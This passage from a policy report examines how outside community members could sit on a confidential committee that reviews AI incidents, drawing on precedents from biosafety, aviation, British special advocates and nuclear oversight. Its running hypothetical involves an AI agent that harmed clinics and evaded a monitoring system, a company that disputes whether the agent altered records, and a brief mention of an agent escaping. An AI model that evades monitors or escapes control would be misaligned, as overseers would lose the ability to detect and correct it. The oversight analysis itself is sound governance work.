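Health advisory boards outside research ethics show a similar imbalance in speaking time. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* reports that in one clinic's board meetings, the patient spoke for 6 percent of the time, front-line staff for 18 percent and administrators for 19 percent. In the last meeting the patient spoke for 13 minutes, about twice the usual amount. *Using ethnographic approaches to document, evaluate, and facilitate virtual community-engaged implementation research* reports that community partners spoke for 18 and 30 percent of the time on two boards that dealt with COVID-19. The shares depend partly on how many people each group sent, and none of these boards judged confidential evidence against a company. Still, the findings suggest that a community member may need several meetings before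 she speaks freely, which is a reason not to bring Whitby in for a single emergency.

### Neighbours on biosafety committees

Institutional biosafety committees review experiments with genetically engineered organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, requires each committee to have at least two members who have no other tie to the institution and who represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. An ethics board needs only one outside member.

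Researchers have paid less attention to how these neighbours behave. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, which campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of institutions for their committees' minutes. It reported that some committees rarely met or produced almost no records, and two outside seats on such a committee would achieve little.

In June 2025, NIH began requiring institutions to post the minutes of new committee meetings online, which made the committees easier to check. The minutes could eventually show how much the community members contribute if they record who raised an objection, but not if they record only an approval.

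A case from Cambridge, Massachusetts, shows what lay people can do with more time. In 1976 the city asked a board of residents whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology should be allowed to carry out certain gene-splicing experiments. None of its members worked in the field. They spent more than 100 hours on the question, including a mock trial in which scientists argued both sides, and unanimously recommended letting the work proceed with safeguards stricter than NIH's. The city council adopted their main proposals in 1977. The residents had two advantages that Whitby would lack. Their board had no expert members who could speak over them, and they could discuss the evidence publicly.

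### The bird-flu papers

The closest parallel to dangerous AI test results began in 2011. Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. NIH's infectious-disease institute had helped fund both teams, which submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

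The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board could only make recommendations. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the board was designed to have 25 voting members with expertise in fields such as microbiology, national security and law enforcement, along with 15 non-voting federal agencies. The voting members were mostly outside experts serving in a personal capacity. One of them was Susan Ehrlich, a retired Arizona appeals judge.

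Members read the unpublished manuscripts, including the methods. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, reports that the board and its working group, sworn to confidentiality, spent hundreds of hours on them in closed meetings. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board judged that the potential benefits for vaccines and for monitoring wild viruses did not justify the security risk.

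Under the board's plan, authorised researchers would still receive the full papers, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* explains. The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need to know should have access (*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*). But officials could not quickly set up a system for deciding who qualified, and export-control and freedom-of-information laws complicated the plan, so the choice became closer to one between publishing everything and publishing almost nothing useful.

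The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012. It received revised manuscripts and a classified briefing, and heard from the two lead scientists and the Dutch and Japanese governments. Members now unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. Four members would have had to switch sides to reverse that result. Both papers appeared within three months.

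The change could reflect good judgement. Fouchier's revised paper made clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died from the virus, and members had heard more about the benefits for monitoring. But one of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers in a way that favoured publication. He wanted the board to hear from disinterested experts as well as scientists with a stake in the research, and he thought the classified briefing was badly incomplete.

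Ehrlich also objected that the director of the institute that had funded the research took part in the discussion as a nonvoting member. She argued that an agency that has paid for an experiment has an interest in seeing it published, so its role should be limited. The equivalent on an AI committee would be an official who had approved a company's model for government use and then joined the discussion of whether it was safe.

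Nobody on the board had the job of representing those who would suffer first in a pandemic, such as poultry workers and nurses. Ehrlich proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission whose members would reflect a range of interests, including the public's. The commission would have its own staff and budget, call its own meetings and set its own agenda. She also wanted community members on the committees that review such research at each institution.

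It is hard to know whether a nurse would have changed the March vote. She might have asked how quickly hospitals could get a vaccine if someone copied the virus, but a majority could have heard the answer and still voted to publish. The case is stronger evidence that independent outsiders can influence decisions about hazardous findings, because the journals held back two important papers for months while they waited for a board that had no power to block publication.

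Secrecy also made it hard for members to respond to leaks. Ehrlich describes leaks about the board's discussions, some of them inaccurate, which members could not correct without breaking their promise of confidentiality. Because these leaks concerned the discussions, they are weak evidence about how safely the board handled the experimental methods.

### Conditions that seem to help

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that gave similar regulatory committees outside members on different terms. The FDA has both voting and nonvoting consumer representatives, but the two groups work on different products, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of a vote. The available evidence supports some of these terms better than others.

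| Condition | Evidence that it helps | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A second outsider | Laboratory experiments on conformity; few direct studies of committees | Moderate in the laboratory, weak for committees |
| A vote | Can decide close results, as the FDA's 7–6 split shows; records dissent | Clear in principle, but its effect on decisions is largely unmeasured |
| A lead role in reviewing part of the file | Observations of ethics boards, where outsiders seldom have one | Suggestive |
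| Training and time | Members' requests for training; the Cambridge residents' board | Weak |
| Staff support | Interviews with lay members; Ehrlich's proposal | Weak |
| Pay | No good comparison of paid and unpaid members | Very weak |
| Influence over agenda and speakers | Complaints after the bird-flu vote | One case, but close to the AI problem |

The best evidence for a second seat comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the 1950s he asked students to compare the lengths of lines after several of his confederates had given the same wrong answer aloud. The students went along with the group in about 37 percent of these trials. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of that level. Whitby might likewise find it easier to question page 19 if a second outsider had also noticed the problem. However, judging an AI incident is much harder than comparing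 lines, and an expert majority is usually worth listening to.

The second outsider does not have to represent the same group as the first. The virologist could help Whitby understand the technical parts of the company's report, and Whitby could tell her which effects on the clinics the report had left out. They might disagree about the restart, so a committee should not treat them as one bloc.

Support from staff may help outside members contribute, but the evidence is limited. *Strengthening health literacy research through consumer engagement* reports interviews with ten members of an Australian community panel, who thought that trust, a sense of belonging and clear structure helped them contribute. Nine of the ten had a university degree. The panel also advised researchers who wanted its help, while a company defending its own incident report may be less welcoming.

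Pay probably affects who can accept a seat more than it affects what members do. A study of serving members would miss people who could not afford to apply, so the lack of evidence that pay increases members' influence is a poor reason not to pay them.

Giving an outsider a lead role takes little effort. The chair could ask Whitby to read the pages on the clinics first, check them against her own logs and open that part of the discussion. The engineers would then have to respond to her account of the damage before they moved on to the repair.

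## Protecting the information: vetting, staged access and penalties

The committee has to decide how to protect the pages about Carol Whitby's clinics before she can read them. Several safeguards usually protect a confidential document, from the label on it to the punishment of a reader who reveals it.

### From the label to the penalty

The committee's staff first sort the document by sensitivity. Sorting keeps dangerous passages away from people who don't need them, and it stops officials from withholding a harmless page because it is next to a dangerous one. The American classification order of 2009 required officials to mark the classified portions of a document, which makes the rest easier to share. It also forbade them to classify information to prevent embarrassment and encouraged cleared readers to challenge labels they thought were wrong. Sorting only requires an outsider to wait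 a while. But it fails when the person choosing the labels has something to hide, because an outsider can't challenge the label on a page she has never seen.

Vetting is meant to keep out people who are open to bribery or blackmail, or who have mishandled secrets before. The American clearance form covers past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, and the check can take months, as trade advisers have found. The answers can also leak. In 2015 the federal personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. With narrow exceptions, only citizens can get a clearance, so the committee might lose a foreign virologist at an American university. Vetting also cannot predict what someone will do later. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member, held a top secret clearance when he posted classified documents in an online chat group.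 Since most AI companies' incident reports are not classified, a committee could often use a quicker commercial check.

Besides preventing deliberate leaks, a confidentiality agreement prevents misunderstandings by specifying what a member may not repeat. Signing takes minutes, but a small charity may want to pay a lawyer to read the agreement first. The duty usually continues after the member leaves, and it can cover information that isn't secret. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, broke a promise to let the agency review his book about the fall of Saigon before publication. The government did not argue that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take his profits. An agreement is much weaker when the harm from a leak exceeds what the signer could pay.

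The need-to-know rule limits how much one careless or dishonest reader can reveal. The European procedure, which normally gives a company's documents to three of 60 experts, is a strict example. The drawback is that an outsider sees only fragments, and somebody else decides which ones she needs. The rule also has to be enforced. Teixeira, whose job was to maintain computer networks, kept his access even after his supervisors caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and told him to stop.

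A secure reading room or a locked-down computer system protects against hackers and unauthorised copying. Whitby would probably have to travel to the room, hand in her phone and leave her notes behind. She could compare her own logs with page 19 only if the committee let her bring them in. A reading room can't stop her from remembering what she read, and its staff may hesitate to search important visitors. In 2003 Sandy Berger, President Clinton's former national security adviser, removed classified documents from the National Archives while preparing for an inquiry into the September 11 attacks. He later pleaded guilty and was fined $50,000.

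Logs and marked copies help investigators find a leaker, which may deter people from leaking. After a secret report on Russian hacking reached a news site in 2017, the National Security Agency's records showed that six people had printed it. One of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. Marked copies differ slightly in wording, so a quotation can identify whose copy it came from. If *k* phrases each have two versions, the committee can make 2^*k* different copies, so four phrases are enough for nine members. Marking fails if the leaker paraphrases the text or compares copies with a colleague.

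Access logs also show what an outside member is investigating. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly entered a drive used by Senate staff who were investigating the agency's interrogation programme. The staff were working on a network that the CIA provided. An AI company should therefore not be the one to keep the record of which pages an outside member opens.

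Recusal, or stepping aside from a matter, guards against an outside member who might secretly use confidential information for her own benefit. She might own shares in a rival company, or her employer might be suing the company under review. She has to disclose her private interests and may lose her say on the subject she knows best. Recusal works only if she declares the conflict before she opens the file, because she can't forget what she has read.

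Requiring readers to return or delete their papers leaves fewer old copies to steal. It also takes away the notes an outsider might need to prove that she had warned the committee, so the committee should keep them for her in a sealed file. Compliance is hard to check. When David Petraeus resigned as CIA director in 2012, he signed a statement that he had no classified material, but he still had notebooks of it that he had earlier shared with his biographer.

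Petraeus received two years' probation and a $100,000 fine, while Winner received more than five years in prison. The charges differed, but an outsider without powerful friends may reasonably fear the harsher treatment. Penalties deter people who expect to be caught, but they don't repair the damage from a disclosure. They also may not apply to every member. A federal statute makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work. It would cover the virologist, who is a special government employee, but probably not Whitby, because a representative is not an employee. Her confidentiality agreement would have to cover trade secrets instead.

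### Unions and aviation safety reports

In an Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees report their own mistakes and other hazards, and their union helps decide what happens next. *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, describes the committee that reviews the reports. It has one representative each from the airline's management, the employees' union (if they have one) and the FAA.

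The committee decides by consensus, which means that every voting representative must voluntarily accept a decision, even if some would have preferred a different one. Suppose a pilot reports that she flew at the wrong altitude. The airline's representative wants her to retrain in a simulator, the union's would prefer a talk with an instructor, and the FAA inspector would accept either. They can choose the talk if the airline's representative finds it acceptable. The representatives' superiors are not supposed to overrule them.

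If the members cannot agree on a report about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative alone decides whether to accept it into the programme, so the union does not have a complete veto. Once a report is accepted, the FAA takes no action against the employee, provided she completes any corrective training. The committee excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations, crime, drug or alcohol problems, and deliberate falsehoods. Neither the airline nor the FAA may use most other written reports to punish the employee, although either may act on evidence it obtained independently.

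Union involvement may encourage reporting, because a pilot who distrusts her managers knows that a union representative will read the report, argue over the remedy and notice if the airline breaks its promise. The union can also leave the programme at any time, for any reason. According to the FAA, much of the information would be unobtainable without these programmes. But that doesn't show how much the union's seat contributes, because the programmes also protect employees from punishment.

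Several programmes lapsed during disputes over that protection. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), a government audit, reports that pilots at American Airlines, Comair, US Airways and Delta ended their programmes over actions taken against pilots who had submitted reports. Many pilots regarded even extra simulator training as punishment. At American, which had taken part for 14 years, the union accused the airline of disciplining captains for inadvertent mistakes and wanted stronger job protection, according to NBC DFW. The airline said that it had wanted to keep the existing terms and that the union had refused to extend them.

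American Airlines' programme ended in October 2008, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008). The two sides agreed to restore it the following March, and Delta's pilots had already rejoined theirs in January. None of these accounts cites a leak as the cause. The pilots objected to how their employers used information the employers were entitled to read. Vetting and secure rooms do not address that problem, so an AI committee would also need a rule on how information may be used. Such a rule could, for example, protect an engineer from losing her job for reporting her own mistake in setting up a test.

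The audit also describes a breach of confidence by the FAA's representative on the committee. In January 2006 a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots reported the accident within 24 hours, and the committee accepted their report. Another FAA inspector complained confidentially to the auditors about that decision, and his complaint prompted the audit. The FAA's representative, who had once been a pilot for the same airline, then passed information about the complaint to the airline. He should probably have stepped aside, but FAA training did not cover this kind of bias.

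The airline and union members received the report as soon as the pilots submitted it, but the FAA's representative first saw it at the committee's meeting, seven days after the accident. When the Office of Inspector General tried to check whether other programmes had accepted reports of accidents, confidentiality rules kept its auditors from seeing the airlines' data. Rules that encourage reporting can therefore also make it hard to check whether a committee is doing its job.

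The union's seat is an imperfect precedent for Whitby's because it represents the people who make reports and fear punishment. In El Paso those people were the pilots, and their programme gave no seat to the dead mechanic's fellow contractors. The closest equivalent on an AI committee would be a representative of the company's engineers. Employees might report more with their own representative on the committee, but giving a company's victims a seat would not necessarily make the company report more.

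### Who may join an accident investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, also shares confidential facts with unions and companies when it investigates accidents. It makes them "parties" to the investigation if they were involved in the accident and can supply technical expertise. NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, the agreement that participants sign, explains that they help gather facts, which NTSB staff analyse independently. Parties may propose findings but have no vote on the cause.

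The NTSB uses several of the safeguards above. It assigns party representatives to groups that study particular parts of the accident, and a party joins only the groups it can contribute to. People who work with cockpit image or audio recordings sign additional promises. Companies mark their commercial secrets, but the regulation published by FindLaw allows the NTSB to share one party's secrets with the others while protecting those secrets as far as possible. A representative needs the lead investigator's approval to pass information to anyone outside the investigation, including colleagues. That restriction normally ends with the fact-finding, but parties may not comment publicly on the possible cause until the board adopts its final report.

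Lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents claimants cannot take part, so that people don't use a safety investigation to prepare a lawsuit. Each participant certifies that he is not there for that purpose. But the facts can still be used in court later, and the manufacturer's engineers will have helped to collect them while the victims' experts will not. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, raised concerns about such conflicts of interest in a study for the NTSB around 2000.

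Victims can therefore be left out. In November 2025 a UPS cargo plane crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, killing three crew members and 11 people on the ground. The NTSB's listed parties are the FAA, UPS, Boeing, the engine maker GE Aerospace, the pilots' union and the Teamsters' airline division. None represents the people on the ground. Under similar rules, Whitby might qualify because she understands the clinics' booking system, but a dialysis patient or the clinics' lawyer would not.

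### Sanctions on UPS, its pilots' union and Boeing

In August 2014 the NTSB removed both UPS and its pilots' union from the investigation of a crash in Birmingham, Alabama, a year earlier. AJC, an Atlanta newspaper, reports that the union had issued a press release calling for stricter rest rules for cargo pilots, which mentioned the crash and the role of fatigue. UPS responded with its own public comments. Neither had consulted the NTSB, and both had agreed not to publish their own analysis before the board met to determine the cause. The acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said it didn't matter which of them had started it.

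UPS protested that it had discussed only facts the NTSB had already released. The case is therefore evidence that a company and a union can both break an agreement, but not that either leaked a secret. AVweb's *NTSB Bars UPS And Pilots Union From Investigation* explains that the NTSB thought early public comments introduced bias and put other parties at a disadvantage. The NTSB also removed the two parties late, since they had already taken part in the fact-finding and the board held its final meeting that September.

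Boeing's breach in 2024 involved non-public information. In January a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 over Portland, Oregon. On June 25 a Boeing executive discussed the investigation at a press briefing without the NTSB's knowledge. NTSB (2024) complained in a letter to Boeing's chief executive that the speaker had released non-public information and speculated about causes, and that some of what she told reporters was either wrong or new to the investigators. The NTSB had already warned Boeing once that year.

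The NTSB considered removing Boeing but let it remain a party. Boeing lost access to the information the investigators produced and could not question other participants at a hearing in August. According to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), the agency also arranged to give details to the Justice Department, which was already investigating the company.

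This penalty was probably less severe for Boeing than it would be for an outsider. Boeing still had its factory records and engineers, so it knew a great deal about the door plug without the NTSB's help. If a committee cut off Whitby's access, she would know only what was in her own logs. Investigators also depend on companies. UPS, the pilots' union and Boeing were all parties again after the Louisville crash because the NTSB needed their expertise. An AI committee would need the AI company's cooperation too, but it could easily replace one outside member. The committee should set the penalties in advance and apply them to companies as well, perhaps by publishing a notice of each breach.

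### Do outside members leak more?

There is little evidence on whether outside committee members are more likely to leak than insiders. The clearest disclosure of non-public facts in the aviation cases came from a company, and the breach in the El Paso case came from a regulator's employee. Petraeus and Berger had held senior government posts, and Teixeira and Winner had access through government work. But about four million Americans have been eligible for clearances in recent years, far more than the number of outside committee members, so officials and contractors would account for most leaks even if outsiders were somewhat more likely to leak.

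A fair comparison would need the number of leaks per reader per year in each group, for material of similar interest to the press. No such figures seem to exist for committees like these, and many leakers are never identified. The absence of leaks from one committee would not settle the question either. If outsiders leaked at the invented rate of 0.5 percent a year used earlier, there would be a 5 percent chance of no leaks in 600 years of membership (0.995^600). A committee with two outside members would take 300 years to reach that total.

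The committee therefore has no good statistical reason to give outsiders less access than officials who need the same pages. It can ask about things that plausibly affect the risk, such as whether a member might use the information in a lawsuit or against a business rival, and whether her office computer is secure.

### Dividing the clinics' report into layers

Suppose Whitby and the virologist sit on a nine-member committee with seven officials, two of whom are security specialists. The committee also hires an independent security adviser, who has no vote. The company's forty-page report covers what its agent did at the clinics and the bank. Before sending the report, the company cancels any stolen passwords and removes them from the text, because no member needs them.

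The committee then uses staged access to divide the report into four layers.

| Layer | Who reads it | What the other members get | What the committee publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and victims | All nine members, without patients' names or the bank's name | Not applicable | The kinds of organisations affected and what happened to them; names only with their consent |
| Causes and safeguards | All nine members | Not applicable | Which limits failed, which warnings staff missed and what the company has changed |
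| Exploitable technical detail | The two security specialists and the adviser | A gist: whether the flaw is fixed, who tested the repair and whether anyone else is still exposed | Nothing until users have had time to install a fix, then a security notice |
| Trade secrets | The chair, one other official, the virologist and the adviser | A gist of any fact that affects the decision | A statement that the committee withheld commercial material, with a date for reviewing it |

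Access to each layer is decided separately, so more trusted people do not automatically see more. The virologist may read the trade secrets because she has no connection with a competitor and someone outside government should check the company's claims. She does not read the exploitable detail, and neither do five of the seven officials. She is not a security specialist and could do little with it, and having fewer readers makes a leak less likely.

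Some passages belong to more than one layer, so the staff have to split them. A sentence might include both the fact that a monitoring system missed the agent and the details of what the system cannot detect. All nine members need to know that the system failed, but if the company still relies on it, those details belong with the exploitable detail. The company may also argue that a long pause would ruin its plans for a new model. Whitby does not need the training schedule, but she needs to know how long a pause the company means, since she will vote on whether training may resume.

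The most serious mistake would be to put page 19 in the wrong layer. On that page, the company claims that its agent altered nothing. This claim concerns harm, so Whitby should see it. But the company could describe the whole page as an account of the agent's technical actions, and then only the two specialists and the adviser would read it. None of them has the clinics' logs, so they might have no reason to doubt the claim.

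The company should therefore only propose the labels, and the committee's staff should decide on them. The adviser, who reads all forty pages, could check whether any fact about the victims is in a restricted layer. Whitby could also receive a list of the withheld pages with a harmless description of each, such as "agent's actions on the booking site", and ask the adviser to recheck them. If the company objected to moving a passage, the chair could decide the same day and give brief written reasons.

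Whitby would read her pages in the committee's room with her own logs beside her. The committee's staff, not the company, would record what she opened. Because the clinics might still sue, she could sign a promise like the NTSB's that she is not there to prepare a claim, and the clinics could have someone else deal with their lawyers. A stricter committee would let her check the facts but ask a representative of another hospital group to vote on the restart. That would remove the conflict over the lawsuit, but the clinics would lose their vote in the one case that concerned them directly.

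## What an outside member may tell others

When Carol Whitby leaves the committee's reading room, the clinics that sent her will want to know what the company's report claims about them. She owes them an answer, because they can't judge her work or decide whether to replace her without knowing what she learned and how she voted. But her confidentiality agreement forbids her to tell them. No group sent the virologist, who therefore doesn't have this conflict.

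Secrecy also stops Whitby from getting information she needs. Suppose she tells the committee that page 19 is wrong, and the company replies in a confidential note that a clinic employee changed the booking records at 2:14 one Tuesday morning. She could check this by asking the employee, but her question would reveal what was in the note.

### British special advocates

In some British court cases, the government relies on evidence that it shows to the judge but not to the other side. A special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, then represents the excluded person's interests in the closed part of the case. *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, a High Court judgment (Chamberlain, 2026), explains that the government's law officers appoint the advocate, who takes no instructions from the excluded person. Some of the first detainees refused to take part because the same law officers advised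 the ministers who had detained them. After a parliamentary committee recommended a change in 2005, the government let excluded people choose from a list of cleared lawyers, and nearly all now do.

An advocate may talk freely to the excluded person until she reads the secret material. After that she needs permission. The excluded person can still write to her through his own lawyer, but under *Special advocate* (2010), a court rule for cases involving Treasury restrictions, she can only acknowledge his letter unless the court directs otherwise.

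*Special Advocates* (Sandhurst, 2023) quotes a 2012 article in which Chamberlain, a former special advocate, imagined that the government accused his client of meeting a terrorist at a particular time. Chamberlain could not ask the client whether he was there, so if the client had an alibi, neither Chamberlain nor the court would learn of it. Whitby likewise cannot ask the employee about the 2:14 claim. Like a special advocate, she could still point out contradictions in the company's evidence, but she could not supply an explanation that only the employee knows.

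### The 2009 rulings on gists

The right to a gist comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), brought by eleven men whom Britain had detained as suspected international terrorists. The court held that a special advocate could not do her job "in any useful way" unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give her effective instructions. It gave the example of a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, who could give an alibi even if he didn't know who had informed on him. But the procedure was unfair if the disclosed allegations were only general and the decision rested solely or decisively on secret evidence.

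Less than four months later, Britain's highest court applied this rule to control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and in some cases came close to house arrest. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), the House of Lords held that a suspect must receive this minimum however strong the secret evidence is. Lord Phillips believed that judges could usually tell when no explanation would change the outcome, but he saw good reasons for a firm rule, because suspicion can rest on misunderstood facts and the public should not have to take justice on trust. Lord Hoffmann followed the European ruling with "very considerable regret", because he thought it was wrong and might destroy the control-order system.

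The government could still keep evidence secret if it stopped relying on that evidence. The home secretary did this in AF's case and revoked his control order. In an earlier case, Baroness Hale observed that authorities under pressure often find they can disclose more than they first thought.

The right to a gist has limits. In the UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure*, the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley found that courts had required a gist when the state severely restricted someone's freedom, but had commonly not required one when people sued the government. The UK Supreme Court also allowed closed evidence in *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an employment claim about security vetting. The clinics would therefore probably have no legal right to a gist in a comparable British dispute.

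An AI committee could adopt the rule voluntarily. If the company wanted the committee to rely on the 2:14 claim, it would have to let Whitby tell the employee what it alleged and when, but it could keep secret how it traced the change. If the company refused to let Whitby tell the employee, the committee would disregard the claim.

### The advocates' own criticisms

In 2021, 33 special advocates sent Ouseley a joint criticism of the system, which they needed official clearance to publish. Their support office asked for clearance on June 8 and got it on June 24, six days before the deadline for evidence, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). Rules that protect secret evidence had therefore also slowed criticism of the system. The advocates also complained that unnamed people had objected to their discussing closed procedures in public. Apart from judges, they are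 the only people outside government who have seen these procedures at first hand.

Communicating with the excluded person is a particular problem for special advocates. Since 2016, an informal arrangement has let them ask government lawyers, instead of the court, to approve a message. In the UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024), ministers agreed to propose adding this arrangement to the court rules, along with a separate channel for confidential messages. Officials still check the ordinary messages for security, so an advocate may have to show her opponents what she wants to ask. Ministers refused to let advocates attend settlement talks, partly because the talks are usually held in insecure rooms. In *Washed-up* (2024), McCullough, one of the most experienced special advocates, called the government's response a "profound disappointment".

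Ouseley reported that judges had considered and rejected the alternative of letting the excluded person's own lawyer read national security material under a promise of secrecy. The client still could not answer the evidence, and the lawyer might reveal something by staying silent. Whitby's silence could also reveal something if she talked freely about every part of the report except the booking records. She should decline to discuss any restricted page, even when the true answer would be harmless.

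A dispute in January 2026 showed how officials can treat an advocate who uses her access well. Rachel Toney represented a Guantánamo detainee who accuses British intelligence of complicity in his torture. She still had secret files from a similar case that had ended, although she had twice asked officials to collect them. In December she used them to help win a ruling on how widely the government had to search for evidence.

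On January 20 a government security officer told her that staff would collect the files that day. She asked them to come later in the week and refused to give up her notes. The staff, who had not seen her reply, went to her office while she was away, opened her safe, took files and notes, and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. One of the staff was on the other side's legal team. Intelligence lawyers had discussed reporting her to her professional regulator.

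Chamberlain found no basis for suggesting that Toney had acted improperly. The government apologised and returned the material. Chamberlain did not find that the entry was unlawful or that the intelligence officers had an improper motive. He also ruled that an advocate needs permission from the court or the government to use secret documents from one case in another.

That last rule would work badly for an AI committee if it applied to the committee's own cases. Whitby, for example, might notice from an old file that a company had promised a year earlier to repair the same monitoring system. Members should have standing permission to use old files in new cases before the same committee. Any staff who collect members' notes should work for neither the company nor the officials pressing for approval.

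### The Omagh families

Bereaved families sometimes do not get a special advocate. A public inquiry is examining whether the British state could have prevented the 1998 bombing in Omagh, Northern Ireland, which killed 29 people. Most of the families and survivors taking part asked to have special advocates at hearings that would exclude them. At a preliminary hearing, the inquiry's lawyers acknowledged that families were suspicious of the state, according to the Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *Hearing Transcript Special Advocate* (2025).

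The chair refused the request. According to the Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *The Ruling on the Participation of a Special Advocate in Statutory Inquiries* (2025), he concluded that Parliament had deliberately left special advocates out of the law on inquiries. He also thought that the inquiry's lawyers could put the families' questions in closed hearings, that the families were not in a contest with the state, and that more lawyers would duplicate work at public expense.

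A committee could use the same argument to exclude Whitby, because its security adviser could ask the company Whitby's questions. This would cost less and limit the number of readers. But the adviser would work for the committee and, as with a European hearing, Whitby could not respond to what the company said. The argument that nobody is in a contest is also unconvincing when the company and the clinics disagree about who changed the records.

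### Outside lawyers at the surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court avoids the conflict over reporting back by using outsiders who have no client. Its judges approve secret surveillance for foreign intelligence and normally hear only from the government. A 2015 law lets them call on an amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", for advice. The court and its appeals court must designate at least five eligible people, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Under the 2015 law, they must appoint one when a case involves a new or significant interpretation of the law, unless they find an appointment inappropriate. The first amicus was Preston Burton, a defence lawyer known for representing accused spies, according to The Intercept (2015).

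An amicus must be eligible for a security clearance. They can read the legal papers the court considers relevant, but cannot appeal if the court rules against their position.

In 2024 Congress strengthened the rule for Section 702, a programme that collects the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. The court must now appoint an amicus when it reviews the programme's procedures, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. But the same law limits amici to the issues that the court identifies, so an amicus who notices a different problem may not be able to argue it.

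The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rarely appoints amici, the outside advisers who assist it. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported 363 applications and certifications in 2023 and no amicus appointments. In July 2024, the court appointed amici four days after the government submitted revised Section 702 procedures, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Most applications concern a particular target and raise no new legal question, so the low number of appointments doesn't prove that judges avoid outsiders.

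Amici have changed at least one important practice. In 2018 they argued that the FBI had to record which of its searches of Section 702 data concerned Americans. The court agreed, its appeals court upheld that part of the decision in 2019, and the FBI changed its procedures. The public learned of the dispute in October 2019, when the government released redacted opinions.

Congress also requires an annual report that names each amicus and gives the number of cases in which the court found an appointment inappropriate, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts explains. An AI committee could likewise publish how often it decided something without an outside member, which would reveal nothing about any incident.

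### European works councils

European works councils represent employees of large companies that operate in several European countries. Under a 2009 directive, council members must tell the workforce or its local representatives about the content and outcome of their meetings with management, but may not reveal information that management expressly gave them in confidence. If management tells the council in confidence that it plans to close a factory, the factory's representative may have to keep this from colleagues, even one who is about to take out a mortgage.

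The European Union revised the directive in 2025. Under the new rules, management may impose secrecy only to protect the company's legitimate interests, according to objective criteria, and must explain why the information is confidential. The duty of secrecy ends when those reasons no longer apply. Management may withhold information if disclosure would seriously harm the company, but must give reasons for that too. Member countries have until January 2028 to put the changes into national law, and most of the changes will apply a year later.

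These rules would help Whitby because they require the company to explain why information must stay secret. She could discuss a software flaw with the clinics once users had installed the fix, without waiting for the company to release her from confidentiality. But management makes the first decision about what is confidential, and a member who disagrees may need a lawyer and several months to challenge that decision.

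German law offers a more immediate solution. It lets works council members pass confidential information to local employee representatives they have to inform, who must then keep it secret too. Whitby could similarly report to five clinic managers who had signed the same agreement she had. They could question her about her vote and replace her if she had neglected their interests, though patients would still have to trust the managers. At the invented leak rate used earlier, 0.5 percent per reader, five more readers would raise a nine-member committee's yearly risk from 4.4 to 6.8 percent.

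### French nuclear information bodies

In France, outsiders join nuclear information bodies to inform the public. A local information commission monitors each major civil nuclear site. Local elected officials hold at least half of the seats, and environmental associations, unions, experts and business representatives share the rest. The commission can order its own studies and must hold at least one public meeting a year. A 2006 law gave these commissions a firm legal basis and created a national High Committee for Transparency and Information on Nuclear Safety, which publishes its opinions. Its 40 members include legislators, officials, and representatives of local commissions, associations, unions and nuclear companies.

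In 2015 the nuclear regulator announced that parts of the reactor vessel at Flamanville, in Normandy, contained too much carbon, which can make steel less tough. The High Committee followed the problem and published a report on it in 2017. A union or environmental group that took part could then discuss the report with its members.

This openness covers safety (accidents and radiation) much better than security against attack. Operators and officials can withhold guard arrangements, details of some nuclear transports and weaknesses that a saboteur could use. In 2018 a French parliamentary inquiry complained that defence secrecy had kept it from checking some of officials' claims. Residents may therefore learn that a pump failed without learning whether intruders could reach it, though either could endanger them.

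The environmental organisation Greenpeace made a similar distinction itself in 2017. It gave French authorities a full report on how attackers might damage pools of spent nuclear fuel, but published only a shortened version.

The French approach would help an AI committee publish information about harm and the company's response. It would help less if an agent escaped, because describing the software flaw behind the escape may also show an attacker how to repeat it.

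### What Whitby could publish

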